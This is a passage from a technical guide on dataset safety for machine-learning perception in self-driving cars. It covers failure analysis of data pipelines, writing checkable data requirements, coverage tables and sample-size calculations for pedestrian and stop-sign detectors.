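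| Annotators skip hard cases | Only the easier night images remain, or pedestrians have no box | Log every skip with a reason; a second person labels a sample | Send skipped images to specialists, who can use laser or radar data to place the box |
| Resampling setting cancels the addition | Night has the same share of training as before | Count conditions in the training batches | Set the share from the data requirement; safety engineer approves changes |

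Suppose a filter removes 1% of the 100,000 daytime images in the original dataset and 40% of the 10,000 new images. It has removed 5,000 of 110,000 images, or 4.5%, which looks harmless. In the Parti analysis, Rismani and colleagues list monitoring how much data the filter removes as the control for a filter that removes too much. That control would probably not reveal this failure, because detecting it requires a separate count for each condition.

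The right threshold also depends on which images the vehicle passes to the detector. Hawkins describes a pre-processing step in the vehicle that can reject an image as too dark, which may trigger a safe state. If the detector will never receive such images, leaving them out of the training data does little harm. A training filter stricter than the vehicle's is dangerous, because the detector will then receive darker images on the road than it saw in training.

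**The minimum box size.** This failure is worse than losing images, because the picture stays in the dataset with the pedestrian unlabelled. A detector normally treats everything outside a box as background, so training penalises it for finding that person. How far away this begins is easy to work out:

height in pixels = focal length in pixels × real height ÷ distance.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a minimum height of 25 pixels, the script deletes a 1.7-metre adult more than 68 metres away and a 1.1-metre child more than 44 metres away. If the safety requirement covers pedestrians within 80 metres, the script contradicts it over the last 12 metres of that range for the adult and the last 36 metres for the child.

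A requirement for complete labelling doesn't necessarily catch skipped images. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* includes a requirement for at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A test set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 correctly annotated fails it. But if a team records 12,000 images, annotators skip the 1,500 hardest and a script deletes the unlabelled ones, the remaining 10,500 pass. To catch this, the check has to start from all the images the team recorded.

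Suppose a sampler setting fixes night images at 1% of each 100,000-image training pass. The model trains on 1,000 night images per pass whether the dataset contains 1,000 or 11,000. Adding the extra 10,000 gives the model more variety over several passes but doesn't increase the weight of night images in training.

These failures also combine. If the filter keeps 60% of the new images, deduplication keeps 60% of those and annotators label 70% of the rest, the number left is

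10,000 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 2,520.

All three steps would satisfy a rule that no step may remove more than half the images in any condition, even though together they remove three-quarters of the measure. The data requirement therefore needs to limit how much the whole pipeline removes.

Countermeasures can also cause failures. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) provides a ready-made FMEA template for eleven steps of machine learning development, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the field. For undetected anomalies, the template recommends automated checks that detect and handle outliers and duplicates. Night images are outliers in a dataset of mostly daytime pictures, so a team that followed this advice without considering them could introduce the first two failures in the table. Each new check should therefore get its own row.

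### Failures in published pipelines

Documented cases are scarce. One reason, according to Rismani and colleagues' study of Parti, is that companies generally treat problems with their internal processes as confidential. The study's 22 failure modes are predictions, though it cites evidence for one kind from researchers who found that many existing filters fail to remove all adult content.

Radlak and colleagues suggest that missing labels in the KITTI driving dataset may explain some of the limits of published detectors trained on it, though poor tuning could also be the cause.

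The two worked examples in this field offer firmer evidence because their developers published what they did. SMIRK's split placed the dataset's only child in the verification data, which would have defeated any measure that called for children in the training data.

One data requirement in the stop-sign example is an equal number of samples for each road sign in the British regulations, which is why the developers merged the rare wildlife warnings into one class. Suppose there were five such signs with 200 images each, and 1,000 images of every other sign. The merged class would have 1,000 images and look balanced, even though each wildlife sign still had only 200. This probably matters little if the car responds to all five in the same way. But if the safety measure had been to add more deer warnings, the class counts after the merge could not show whether anyone had done so.

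### How far to trust the analysis

One objection is that the results depend on who does the analysis. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that their findings would change with their assumptions. One author led the work and spent 10 to 12 hours applying each method to each part of the system. Nobody on the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

The risk priority number makes this dependence easy to overlook. In the worked table, every failure can end with the car hitting a pedestrian, so severity is the same throughout, say 9. One analyst might score the filter 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection, and the sampler 3 for occurrence and 9 for detection. The numbers are then 216 and 243, so work starts with the sampler. A colleague who thinks the sampler's failure is easier to detect might score its detection 5, which reduces its number to 135, so work would start with the filter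 instead.

Automation only partly helps. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews systems that learn from old FMEAs to assign risk priority numbers as experts would. This makes the scores more consistent, but the systems will repeat any mistakes the experts made. The review also describes work that used operational data from industrial equipment to predict faults with about 95% accuracy. That approach is more promising, but it requires records of what went wrong.

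The analysis also depends on which steps the analysts include. The 2025 template has no separate step for labelling, although a mistake there can undo a measure completely. In *The ML FMEA in Action*, Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026) added a step for constructing the right answers that a model learns from, and another for the hazard analysis of the whole system. They also rewrote the scoring criteria, because the traditional ones were ambiguous for machine learning. They illustrate the additions with a self-driving vehicle and a humanoid robot, and call the method proven, but the contributions they list don't include a comparison of the failures predicted using an FMEA with those that later occurred. Without one, it is hard to know how many failures the method misses.

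A team can replace many of these opinions with measurements by running the data pipeline again. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) notes that ratings based on data are preferable. Its occurrence scale runs from failures in fewer than 0.01% of cases to failures in more than 5%, which it describes as inevitable. If the team marks 1,000 night images, puts them through the filter and finds that 400 are missing, the 40% loss gives the failure the highest occurrence score.

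The same scale gives its worst rating to failures that have more than a 20% chance of going undetected. The team can also test how well the checks detect failures by introducing faults into a copy of the pipeline, such as a brightness threshold set too high, without telling the people who run the checks. If the checks missed 20% of faults, the chance of catching 14 in a row would be 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. Catching all 14 is therefore reasonable evidence that the checks miss fewer than 20%, provided the faults are varied and resemble real ones.

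Such tests measure only the failures someone has listed. To find others, two groups can analyse the same pipeline separately and compare their lists. In 2025, Schmitt and colleagues also suggested revisiting the FMEA after a failure in the field to see whether the team had dealt with its cause. A team that records whether the failure was in the FMEA table, and what score it had, can start to assess its predictions.

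## Writing data requirements that can be checked

Analyses of the vehicle and of the pipeline both produce general requests such as "more covered stop signs". The team has to turn each request into a data requirement precise enough that an outsider who checks the dataset gets the same answer as the team. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) treats every data requirement as a testable obligation on the pipeline. Published data requirements often aren't testable, including some written to illustrate safety standards.

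### Rewriting a vague requirement

Consider the requirement "The data shall contain enough images of partly covered stop signs." No dataset could clearly fail it, because nobody has decided how many images are enough. A team could fix it in six steps (the figures are illustrative):

1. Name the hazard. The car misses a stop sign and enters a junction at speed, which SR1 exists to prevent. The dangerous error is missing the same sign in every frame, so the team should count signs, not frames.
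2. Name the split. The signs have to be in the training split after filtering and deduplication. The verification data needs its own requirement.
3. Define the attribute. A sign is covered to the extent that another object hides its face. Graffiti counts as damage instead.
4. Describe the measurement. Annotators outline the visible part of the face, then the whole face, estimating any hidden edges. The hidden share is 1 − (visible area ÷ whole area).
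5. Set a threshold and a tolerance. The team wants 300 signs in each of three bands. Annotators will disagree by a few percentage points, so a sign counts only if two of them independently put it in the same band.
6. Define a pass. Every band must reach 300, and a sign that nobody has measured doesn't count.

The result is longer, but it leaves much less to argue about:

> To reduce the risk that the car misses a covered stop sign (SR1), the training split, after filtering and deduplication, shall contain at least 300 different stop signs in each of three bands. The bands are 10–30%, 31–50% and 51–70% of the sign's face hidden by another object, to the nearest percent. Two annotators shall measure each sign independently, and a sign counts only if both put it in the same band.

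A second requirement should specify a similar number of places where branches hang at the same height with no stop sign behind them, so that the detector doesn't learn to associate branches with signs.

Defining the attribute can be the hardest step. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) try to define a pedestrian as an object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, standing up. Almost anything that fits is a pedestrian, but the definition leaves out a person in a wheelchair or one whose head is hidden. It also relies on words like "leg" that are just as hard to define. Salay and Czarnecki accept that such a definition will be partial, so annotators applying a data requirement also need example pictures and a record of how the team decided borderline cases.

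Somebody also has to record the attribute. A team can't count covered signs if nobody noted which signs were covered. In a medical dataset that *Metric Hub* (2026) assesses, the measurements are 100% complete, but the metadata, which covers 26 features, is only 37% complete. *Reshaping the SDLC* recommends data contracts, in which the data's producers and users agree on its format, meaning and quality before anyone writes pipeline code. Such a contract could include the need to measure covered signs.

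### Lists of properties

Teams often use a list of data properties to check that they haven't forgotten a kind of requirement. AMLAS has four: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Abbaspour and colleagues' paper on dataset safety lists the nine in ISO/PAS 8800. The final draft of ISO/IEC 5259-2, a data quality standard for machine learning in general, has 23. The table groups the main properties roughly by subject.

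| Subject | AMLAS | ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO/IEC 5259-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the task | Relevance | – | Relevance |
| Range of cases | Completeness | Completeness | Completeness, diversity |
| Proportions | Balance | Representativeness | Balance, representativeness |
| Truth of recordings and labels | Accuracy | Accuracy, correctness | Accuracy, precision |
| Leaks between training and test data | – | Independence | – |
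| Damage during processing | – | Integrity | – |
| Age of the data | – | Temporality | Currentness, timeliness |
| Ability to reconstruct and check | – | Traceability, verifiability | Traceability, auditability |

The four AMLAS properties describe what is in a dataset, while most of those that ISO/PAS 8800 adds concern how people handled it. A dataset could contain every covered sign the team asked for and still fail on independence if neighbouring frames of the same signs are also in the test data. AMLAS deals with separate datasets and record-keeping in other steps, so the gaps in its column are smaller than they look. The longest list isn't necessarily the most useful, since properties such as portability (also in ISO/IEC 5259-2) will rarely affect a hazard.

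The word "completeness" can also mean different things. *Metric Hub* uses it for the share of fields that contain a value, while AMLAS uses it for how well the data covers the operating conditions. If a system operates at night, a dataset with every field filled in but no night images is complete only in the first sense. ISO/PAS 8800 includes both meanings in its definition, so a requirement for "completeness" should specify which one the team will check.

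### Balance and representativeness

A dataset is balanced if every class or condition has the same number of examples. It is representative if the proportions match those the system will meet in use. A dataset can be both only if all classes or conditions are equally common in use.

Salay and Czarnecki point out that a representative training set may contain too few safety-critical cases, because these are often rare. They propose conditioning coverage on risk, so that the inputs with the highest risk are better represented and the model makes fewer errors on them. They don't give a formula, but one simple approach is to divide the training images among conditions in proportion to the harm each condition causes with the current model. The table does this for 10,000 images of stop signs, using illustrative figures and assuming that every missed sign is equally dangerous.

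| Condition | Share of signs met | Missed by current model | Representative | Balanced | By risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 90% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 3,333 | 2,500 |
| Rain | 9% | 1% | 900 | 3,333 | 2,500 |
| Covered, at night | 1% | 18% | 100 | 3,333 | 5,000 |

Covered signs at night are only 1% of the signs the car encounters, but they cause half of the misses, so they make up half of the images. If nearly every night image shows a stop sign, the detector may start to report signs that aren't there, so the extra images have to include night scenes without a stop sign.

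Test data needs its own proportions. The model in the table would miss 0.36% of signs on the road but 6.4% in a balanced test set. In a representative test set of 1,000 signs, only 10 would be covered signs at night, too few to measure how well the model detects them. Hawkins notes that verification data should not be balanced like the development data, and adds extra images of extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as a covered sign in fog and low light. An overall score on such data doesn't estimate performance on the road, so the team has to report each condition separately or weight the results by how often each condition occurs.

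"Representative" is also incomplete until someone decides what the data should represent. Borg and colleagues compared SMIRK's pedestrians with Swedish statistics. People under 20 make up 23% of the population and 27% of pedestrians in accidents, but only 12% of pedestrians in deadly accidents. Adult men make up 39% of the population, 31% of pedestrians in accidents and 57% of those in deadly ones. The team aimed for the proportions in deadly accidents, then raised the share of women from 31% to 37.5% for fairness. These choices are defensible, but they apply to the whole dataset, not to the development data, which contains no children.

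A team that does want balance can put a number on it. *Metric Hub* uses the Hill number, which can be read as the effective number of groups. With two equal groups it is 2. In one common version, a split of 80% to 20% gives

1 ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²) = 1.47,

which is also the value *Metric Hub* reports after deliberately disturbing the balance between the sexes. When it disturbed the balance between recording devices, the class balance and the variety of ages changed as well. A team that adjusts its data to meet one balance requirement should therefore check the others again.

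### The five stop-sign requirements

Hawkins gives five example data requirements for the stop-sign detector. Only DR2 is clear as written.

- DR1: all images must be "sufficiently representative" of those from the car's camera.
- DR2: every road sign in the images must be one found on UK roads.
- DR3: each box must contain the whole sign, including any hidden part.
- DR4: there must be an equal number of samples for each sign in the UK regulations.
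- DR5: there must be samples of each viable combination of the conditions in MLR2.

DR1 has no pass criterion. A footnote lists factors to consider, such as the type of camera and its position on the vehicle, but not how close the match must be. The developers later accept a different camera because its performance is comparable and its resolution identical, so they state a criterion only when they give their judgement. Gauerhof and colleagues similarly accepted a public pedestrian dataset whose cameras were mounted below the rear-view mirror, although their own car's camera was above it, because they judged the difference insignificant. They were probably right, but if another assessor disagreed, there would be no stated criterion to settle the matter. A checkable DR1 could require identical resolution and a mounting height within 10 cm of the car's own, a difference that changes the viewing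 angle by about a tenth of a degree at 50 metres.

DR3 has a lower limit but no upper one, so a box around the entire picture would pass. Gauerhof and colleagues prevent this with a second requirement, reused in SMIRK, that no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the pedestrian. For a person 60 cm wide, that allows a sideways error of 6 cm, well within the 50 cm allowed by their safety requirement. Their car has a stereo camera, which can measure distance directly. But if a system calculated distance from the height of the box, a box 10% too tall would put a pedestrian 50 metres away about 4.5 metres too close. A team with a single camera would need to repeat the calculation before adopting the 10% limit.

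DR4 has no tolerance, so a dataset with 1,000 samples of one sign and 1,001 of another would fail. It also doesn't specify which data split it applies to, although Hawkins doesn't want the verification data balanced in this way.

DR5 sets no minimum number, so one image per combination is enough, but the original collection may be too small to provide even that. It has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, or about 1,200 per class if the classes are equal, as DR4 requires. MLR2's conditions produce 1,728 combinations, and Hawkins wants the conditions present for all classes. Real images alone could therefore satisfy both DR4 and DR5 only if at least 30% of the combinations were not "viable", a word that the example doesn't define.

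### A limit that nobody has to approach

Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm write requirements with explicit numbers, pass criteria and test cases. This is a clear improvement on vague words like "sufficiently", but their examples show that a requirement can be easy to check and still do little for safety.

The first, DSR 01, requires at least 2,200 frames in the real-world test dataset. It specifies the split and the threshold but no attribute, so less than four minutes of driving on one empty road, recorded at 10 frames per second, would satisfy it.

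DSR 03 limits the occlusion of annotated pedestrians to 70%. Its six test cases all lie between 69.8% and 70.2%, so they test only the upper limit. A dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible also meets the requirement. If the hazard analysis had required half-hidden pedestrians, checking the dataset against DSR 03 would not reveal that there were none.

The precision is also questionable. If a distant pedestrian's box is 16 by 40 pixels, 0.1% of its area is less than one pixel, and no annotator can estimate a hidden outline that accurately. The difference between 70.0% and 70.1% is useful for testing the checking software's arithmetic, but it gives little information about the pedestrians.

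DSR 03 should be two requirements. One would specify how annotators handle pedestrians who are more than 70% hidden, for example by marking them so that training ignores that part of the image. The other would set a minimum number of different pedestrians in each occlusion band up to 70%.

### SMIRK's twenty requirements

SMIRK has 20 data requirements: seven for relevance, seven for completeness, three for balance and three for accuracy. Borg and colleagues adapted most of them from Gauerhof and colleagues, who had asked for a "sufficient range" of environments, pedestrians, distances, occlusion and system failures. Borg's team replaced "sufficient" to make the requirements more specific.

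Replacing vague wording worked best where the team had a specific alternative. "Sufficient range of distances" became all distances from 10 to 100 metres, and "sufficient range of pedestrians" became all types in the ODD. But the new wording for occlusion requires only "different levels", which two levels would satisfy, and the requirement on system failures now specifies only "a range of examples". Two of the balance requirements call for representation that "ensures AI fairness" by gender and by age, without setting a threshold.

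Even a definite range needs a stated method of measurement. One requirement covers pedestrians from standing still up to running at 15 km/h. As evidence that the data meet it, Borg and colleagues plot box shapes, whose variety suggests walking and running. However, the scripts that generated the images move every pedestrian at 1, 2, 3 or 4 metres per second, so the data contain no stationary pedestrians, although the ODD includes them. Counting the images by speed would have revealed this gap.

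The team also published a traceability matrix, a grid that links each safety requirement for the learned component to the data requirements that support it. The table summarizes the part of the matrix on safety and performance.

| Safety requirement | Linked data requirements |
|---|---|
| Identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios | All in the matrix except the one on non-pedestrian objects |
| Reject input unlike the training data | Non-pedestrian objects, environment, gender, age |
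| 93% accuracy within 80 m | Pace, viewing angle, distance, occlusion, system failures |
| At most 7% missed within 50 m | Pedestrian types |
| At most 0.1% false detections per image | Non-pedestrian objects, environment, pace, viewing angle, distance, occlusion, system failures |
| At most one miss in five frames | None |
| Position within 50 cm | Distance, three requirements on labels |
| At least 10 frames per second | None |

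An empty row marks a safety requirement that lacks support in the data. Speed depends on the software and hardware, so its empty row is reasonable. The empty row for misses in five consecutive frames is harder to defend, because testing for them creates a data requirement: the test data must keep its sequences intact.

The row on missed pedestrians has a more serious problem. It links only to pedestrian types, although most of the detector's misses in internal testing were in images with occlusion. An engineer following the matrix from this row to reduce misses would find no reason to add images of occluded pedestrians. The test plan also mistakenly links the slice of occluded pedestrians to the requirement on viewing angles.

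Reading the matrix from data requirements back to safety requirements shows which data requirements have no stated purpose. The printed matrix has columns for only 19 of the 20 data requirements. It omits DAT-BAL-REQ3, which requires both positive and negative examples. Borg and colleagues say that the background of every image already provides negative examples, so they included the requirement mainly to match the earlier work and to anticipate assessors' questions.

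DAT-BAL-REQ3 clearly relates to ghost braking, the SMIRK hazard that the driver can't counteract. Without its safety cage, the detector produced false detections in 0.42% of internal test images within 80 metres, four times the limit, and it mistook cones for pedestrians about twice as often as it did spheres. Only 0.23% of the development images contain a plain shape, always a cylinder. More shapes might not have solved the problem, but a hazard column in the matrix would have given someone a reason to ask how many negative examples were needed to address the hazard.

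Software can find a missing column by comparing two lists of identifiers. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) describes a graph that stores every link from the requirement, through a metric and a test case, to the recorded result. It argues that earlier work on testing machine learning lacks such a machine-checkable chain. A graph would reveal an unlinked requirement like DAT-BAL-REQ3, but the row on missed pedestrians would pass because it has a link. Someone who knows the test results would still have to judge whether that link is the right one.

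### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

A figure such as 300 signs is often no better justified than "enough". Abbaspour and colleagues want reviewers to confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the ODD, but they don't show a calculation. They also find that thresholds for benchmark datasets usually come from a published baseline or a leaderboard. Such thresholds measure progress against other models and need not relate to a hazard.

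For test data, a team can calculate the number. If a detector missed 5% of covered signs, the probability of it finding 59 independently chosen ones in a row would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

A test on 59 signs without a miss is reasonable evidence that the miss rate is below 5%. The team needs 299 signs without a miss for similar evidence that the rate is below 1%.

No comparable formula exists for training data, but the team can measure how the miss rate changes as it adds data. For example, it could train the same model with 100, 200, 300 and 600 covered signs and test each version on signs left out of training. If the miss rates are 12%, 8%, 5% and 4.8%, then 300 signs is a sensible threshold for that model, provided that a 5% miss rate is acceptable. The team should repeat the experiment if it changes the model.

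Some limits follow from the design of the vehicle. SMIRK checks for a pedestrian when a collision is less than 4 seconds away. A car travelling at 70 km/h and a pedestrian running towards it at 15 km/h are about 94 metres apart 4 seconds before they collide, so it makes sense for the data to extend to 100 metres. Human ability can provide another limit. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes work that derives reliability requirements from image changes that don't affect how well people see. Similarly, the team could require images of signs covered up to the point where drivers stop recognising them.

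Taking thresholds from existing data is riskier. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (2026) sorts the ISO/IEC measures into those that software can compute from the data alone, those that need parameters and those that need expert knowledge. It also presents a library of 20 measures that learns its parameters from clean reference data, so an expert doesn't have to set them. The library detects errors that the researchers deliberately introduced. But a clean reference dataset can still contain no covered signs, and thresholds learned from it wouldn't reveal that they were missing.

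All of these methods still require judgement, since somebody has to decide that a 5% miss rate is acceptable. But if the team records the reason for a threshold alongside it, an assessor can challenge that reason. The team should write down both before it counts the data, or it will be tempted to choose a threshold that the data already meets. If it then finds only 180 suitable signs, the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle should decide whether to collect more, accept the extra risk or restrict where the car may drive.

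## Checking that the dataset covers the hazardous conditions

Once a data requirement names a condition, a split and a threshold, checking it is mostly a matter of counting. The team builds a coverage table, which shows how many examples the dataset has of each condition and of conditions in combination. This takes six steps:

1. Turn each hazardous condition in the ODD into an attribute with defined levels, such as no, low, medium or high rain.
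2. Tag every image with a level for each attribute.
3. Cross-tabulate the tags, so that each cell of the table counts one combination.
4. Compare the cells with the data requirement.
5. Fill the gaps with new examples.
6. Count again, because new images also change other cells.

Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues give an example of the first step's output in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*. Their detector stops a robot arm when a worker comes near. Each entry in their ODD includes limits and the assumptions behind them. For example, one entry sets walking speed at 1.6 metres per second and includes which people the limit applies to.

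For the requirement that asks for 300 different stop signs in each band of obscuration, the table could look like this (the figures are illustrative):

| Share of sign hidden | Day, dry | Day, rain | Night, dry | Night, rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–30% | 410 | 62 | 38 | 4 | 514 |
| 31–50% | 255 | 31 | 19 | 0 | 305 |
| 51–70% | 148 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 167 |

The first two bands pass and the third is 133 signs short. The table also shows almost no covered signs on rainy nights, a gap that the requirement doesn't mention. If the crew records all 133 missing signs on dry afternoons, the dataset will pass and this gap will remain. Before sending the crew out, the team should ask the safety engineers whether individual cells need their own minimum. Abbaspour and colleagues treat filling gaps as a planning problem, where the aim is to cover as many missing combinations as possible with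 as little driving as possible.

### The stop-sign images

The developers in Hawkins's example removed the non-British signs from the German images to make the data relevant, but this didn't add any missing British signs. The British regulations contain several hundred signs and the collection has only 43 classes, so most of the signs for which DR4 requires an equal number of samples have none. This gap hardly matters for the stop sign, which looks the same in both countries.

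The developers checked the metadata and found rare classes, which they merged. They also counted images by the features in MLR2 and found too few images of heavy rain. Simple mathematical models produced the synthetic fog, and generative AI produced glare and rain. The developers then checked a random sample of the AI-generated images.

However, DR5 sets no minimum number for judging a shortage. The reported shortfall also concerns heavy rain as a whole, whereas DR5 requires every viable combination of features.

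### More combinations than images

MLR2's six factors (with 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 levels) give 1,728 combinations for each of the 43 classes of sign, so the full table has 1,728 × 43 = 74,304 cells. The developers set aside 20% of the roughly 52,000 images for internal testing, which left about 41,600. Even if each of those belonged in a different cell, 44% of the cells would be empty.

The real share would be much higher, because most images show ordinary conditions. Suppose 1% of the images show heavy rain, 10% are dark, and the two are unrelated. Then only 52 of the 52,000 images show both, and there are 6,192 cells for them to fill.

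The word "viable" lets a team remove impossible combinations. If "glare" means glare from low sun, it can't occur in the dark, so the team can remove 432 of the 1,728 combinations. Ruling out glare in dense fog removes another 216. The remaining 1,080 combinations make 46,440 cells, fewer than the number of images. But headlights also cause glare at night, so the first exclusion could remove a real hazard from the table. The team should record a reason for each exclusion, as it does for each threshold.

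Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a strict rule: remove a combination only if it is provably infeasible or non-critical, and keep it if in doubt. They applied the rule to an experimental neural network that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Dividing height difference, vertical speed and time to closest approach into bins gave 192,000 combinations. With t seconds left and a maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute, an aircraft can only get dangerously close if the height difference is at most

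100 + (3,200 ÷ 60) × t feet.

Removing larger differences, and encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, left 76,416 combinations. The first exclusion follows from physics, but the second is more debatable because a faulty network could output an instruction that turns a departing aircraft back towards the other one.

The dataset had 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations, but it filled only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.4%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 left after the exclusions (2.6%). The exclusions removed more than two-thirds of the filled combinations. Nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, so the low percentages aren't surprising, but they show that the number of rows is a poor measure of coverage. The analysis also lists the empty combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulations.

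### Pairwise coverage

If even the viable combinations are too many, a team can settle for pairwise coverage. This means that every level of one factor occurs at least once with every level of every other factor. In MLR2, three pairs of factors have 4 × 4 combinations of levels, nine have 4 × 3, and three have 3 × 3:

3 × 16 + 9 × 12 + 3 × 9 = 183.

Each image covers 15 of these value pairs, one for each pair of factors. About 20 well-chosen images can therefore cover all 183.

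This shortcut relies on the assumption that most failures depend on only a few factors (*TestifAI*, 2026). Pairwise coverage does not guarantee that the data includes every combination of three factors. MLR2 has 847 combinations of three levels, and 20 images can include at most 400 of them. The missing combinations could include a partly covered sign in fog and low light, which Hawkins's developers added to the verification data on the advice of experts.

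The guarantee also depends on how the team defines its factors, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out. If rain and fog are separate factors, pairwise coverage doesn't ensure that every combination of rain, fog and glare levels appears in an image. Pairwise coverage does ensure this if the team merges rain and fog into one factor with 16 levels, but it then requires at least 16 × 4 = 64 images.

Borg and colleagues used pairwise selection to reduce 2,430 combinations to 25 scenarios for SMIRK's system tests in the simulator. The combinations varied the pedestrian's starting point, distance, appearance, speed and direction, and the car's speed. The 25 scenarios can't cover every pair of values, although Borg and colleagues describe the pairwise coverage as complete. Six appearances and five directions make 30 pairs, and each scenario tests only one of them. The published list contains 21 of those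 pairs and omits, for example, a child walking straight towards the car. An assessor can often spot this kind of error by taking the two parameters with the most values, multiplying their numbers of values, and comparing the result with the number of tests.

A table can also look complete because it omits a condition. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, studied a network that finds railway tracks in images taken from trains. Their dataset covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, but the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy. When they added artificial fog to all the test images, the average overlap between the predicted and true areas fell from 57.68% to 43.87%.

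*What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures from earlier research: how much of the ODD the recordings cover, and how much of the recorded driving fits the list of scenario categories. The second can help find conditions missing from the list, because recordings that fit no category may show one.

### How many cases a cell needs

In Stefani and colleagues' method, a single example fills a cell. They point out that this shows only that someone tested the condition, not that the model behaves correctly in it. For test data, a team can calculate how many examples it needs. If the detector misses a share p of signs in some condition, the probability that it finds n independent signs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To make that probability at most 5%, the team needs

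n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p).

This gives the 59 signs for a 5% miss rate and the 299 for 1% from the discussion of thresholds. For small values of p, n is roughly 3 ÷ p, so a limit of one miss in 100,000 takes about 300,000 signs. If the team wants to allow one miss, it needs 93 signs instead of 59 to support the 5% limit, and it should choose a plan before testing.

Testing all 1,728 combinations at the 5% limit would take 1,728 × 59 = 101,952 signs. Most teams will have to merge cells, but should merge only those where they have reason to expect similar behaviour. If the detector missed 5% of signs in each of 100 conditions, about five of those conditions would still pass by chance.

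The formula assumes that the cases are independent, and frames of the same sign aren't. A common correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of frames per sign and r is the correlation between results for frames of the same sign. With 60 signs, 10 frames of each and a correlation of 0.9, the 600 frames are worth

600 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.9) ≈ 66

independent cases.

Kurzidem and colleagues' detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 people in a deliberately difficult test set, or about 25%. If the frames were independent, as they state their calculation requires, the probability of missing someone in nine consecutive frames would be 0.2518⁹, or about 4 in a million, which is below their limit of 10 in a million. But one of the weaknesses they found was a person bending down to tie a shoe, who will probably stay in that position for more than nine frames, so those misses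 would probably not be independent. Their limit is also a rate per hour, while the 4 in a million applies to a single group of nine frames, and an hour of video at 10 frames per second contains 4,000 such groups.

Whether to count images, scenarios or individual children depends on what is being tested. SMIRK's verification data has about 69,000 images from 616 scenarios with a child, and the same simulated child appears in all of them. The data therefore provides up to 616 cases for testing whether the detector can follow a child along different paths, but only one for testing whether it recognises children in general.

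### When the tags are wrong

All of these counts depend on accurate tags, and counts of rare conditions are the most vulnerable to tagging errors. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images show heavy rain. A tagger correctly tags 90 of them but also wrongly tags 5% of the other 9,900, which adds 495 images. Only 15% of the 585 tagged images actually show heavy rain. The dataset would appear to meet a requirement for 500 such images, even though it contains only 100.

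A person can correct the count by checking a random sample of the tagged images. If 30 of 200 really show heavy rain, the estimate is 585 × 0.15, or about 88 images. The team should report a range around this figure and compare the lower end with the requirement.

Tagging errors also add up when tags are combined. If each of six tags is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all six are right for 0.95⁶ ≈ 74% of images. When one image is enough to fill a cell in the table, a single wrong tag can fill a cell that should be empty.

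Vision-language models, which relate images to text, have made tagging much less work because nobody has to train a separate model for each condition. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares each image with two short descriptions, such as a daytime and a night-time scene, and chooses the closer match. A small difference between the two scores indicates an uncertain tag, so a person could check those images first. The method uses only two options because finer grades complicate the analysis and reduce accuracy. This is a problem for a table like the stop-sign one, which has four levels of rain.

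*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) uses vision-language models to recognise 232 concepts, compared with 24 in an earlier system. These include the kind of tags a hazard analysis needs, with 12 for weather and 42 for conditions that could cause trouble, such as hard-to-read signs.

The team needs to measure a tagger's accuracy separately for each tag that a safety requirement depends on, using the team's own definitions. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) tested three models on 800 frames from northern Europe, with 100 for each combination of four weather conditions and day or night, and found that accuracy varied substantially between conditions. Some errors may also reflect different labelling conventions. For example, a model might label a scene snowy because snow is lying on the road, while the dataset uses that label only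 for falling snow.

### Automated data tests

Software can calculate some properties directly from the files, without a tagger. Borg and colleagues wrote tests of these properties for SMIRK with the open-source tool Great Expectations, and they run them on both existing and new data. The simplest tests check that each image has the same dimensions as the camera's images and that every bounding box lies inside its image. Others check that pedestrians appear in enough different parts of the image, at a range of distances, and in boxes of different shapes.

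For properties that are hard to turn into a rule, the team compares new images with a set it knows to be good. SMIRK's ODD includes only clear daylight, so a batch of night-time images would stand out by its colours.

These tests are easy to repeat after every change, but they find only the problems that somebody thought to test for. For instance, they didn't reveal that SMIRK's data contain no stationary pedestrians. Comparing new images with old ones can also work against a data measure. If a team extended the ODD to include night driving but forgot to update the colour test, the test would flag the night images that the measure required. The most useful automated test for a data measure usually checks the requirement directly, for example by counting the different covered signs in each band of the training split.

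### Proportions and the model's own view

A table with few empty cells can still have the wrong proportions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, divided the height difference between two aircraft into 100 bins and found data in about 90% of them. But most of the data lay within 500 feet of the other aircraft's height, while the target distribution extended to 2,800 feet. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

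D = Σ P × ln(P ÷ Q),

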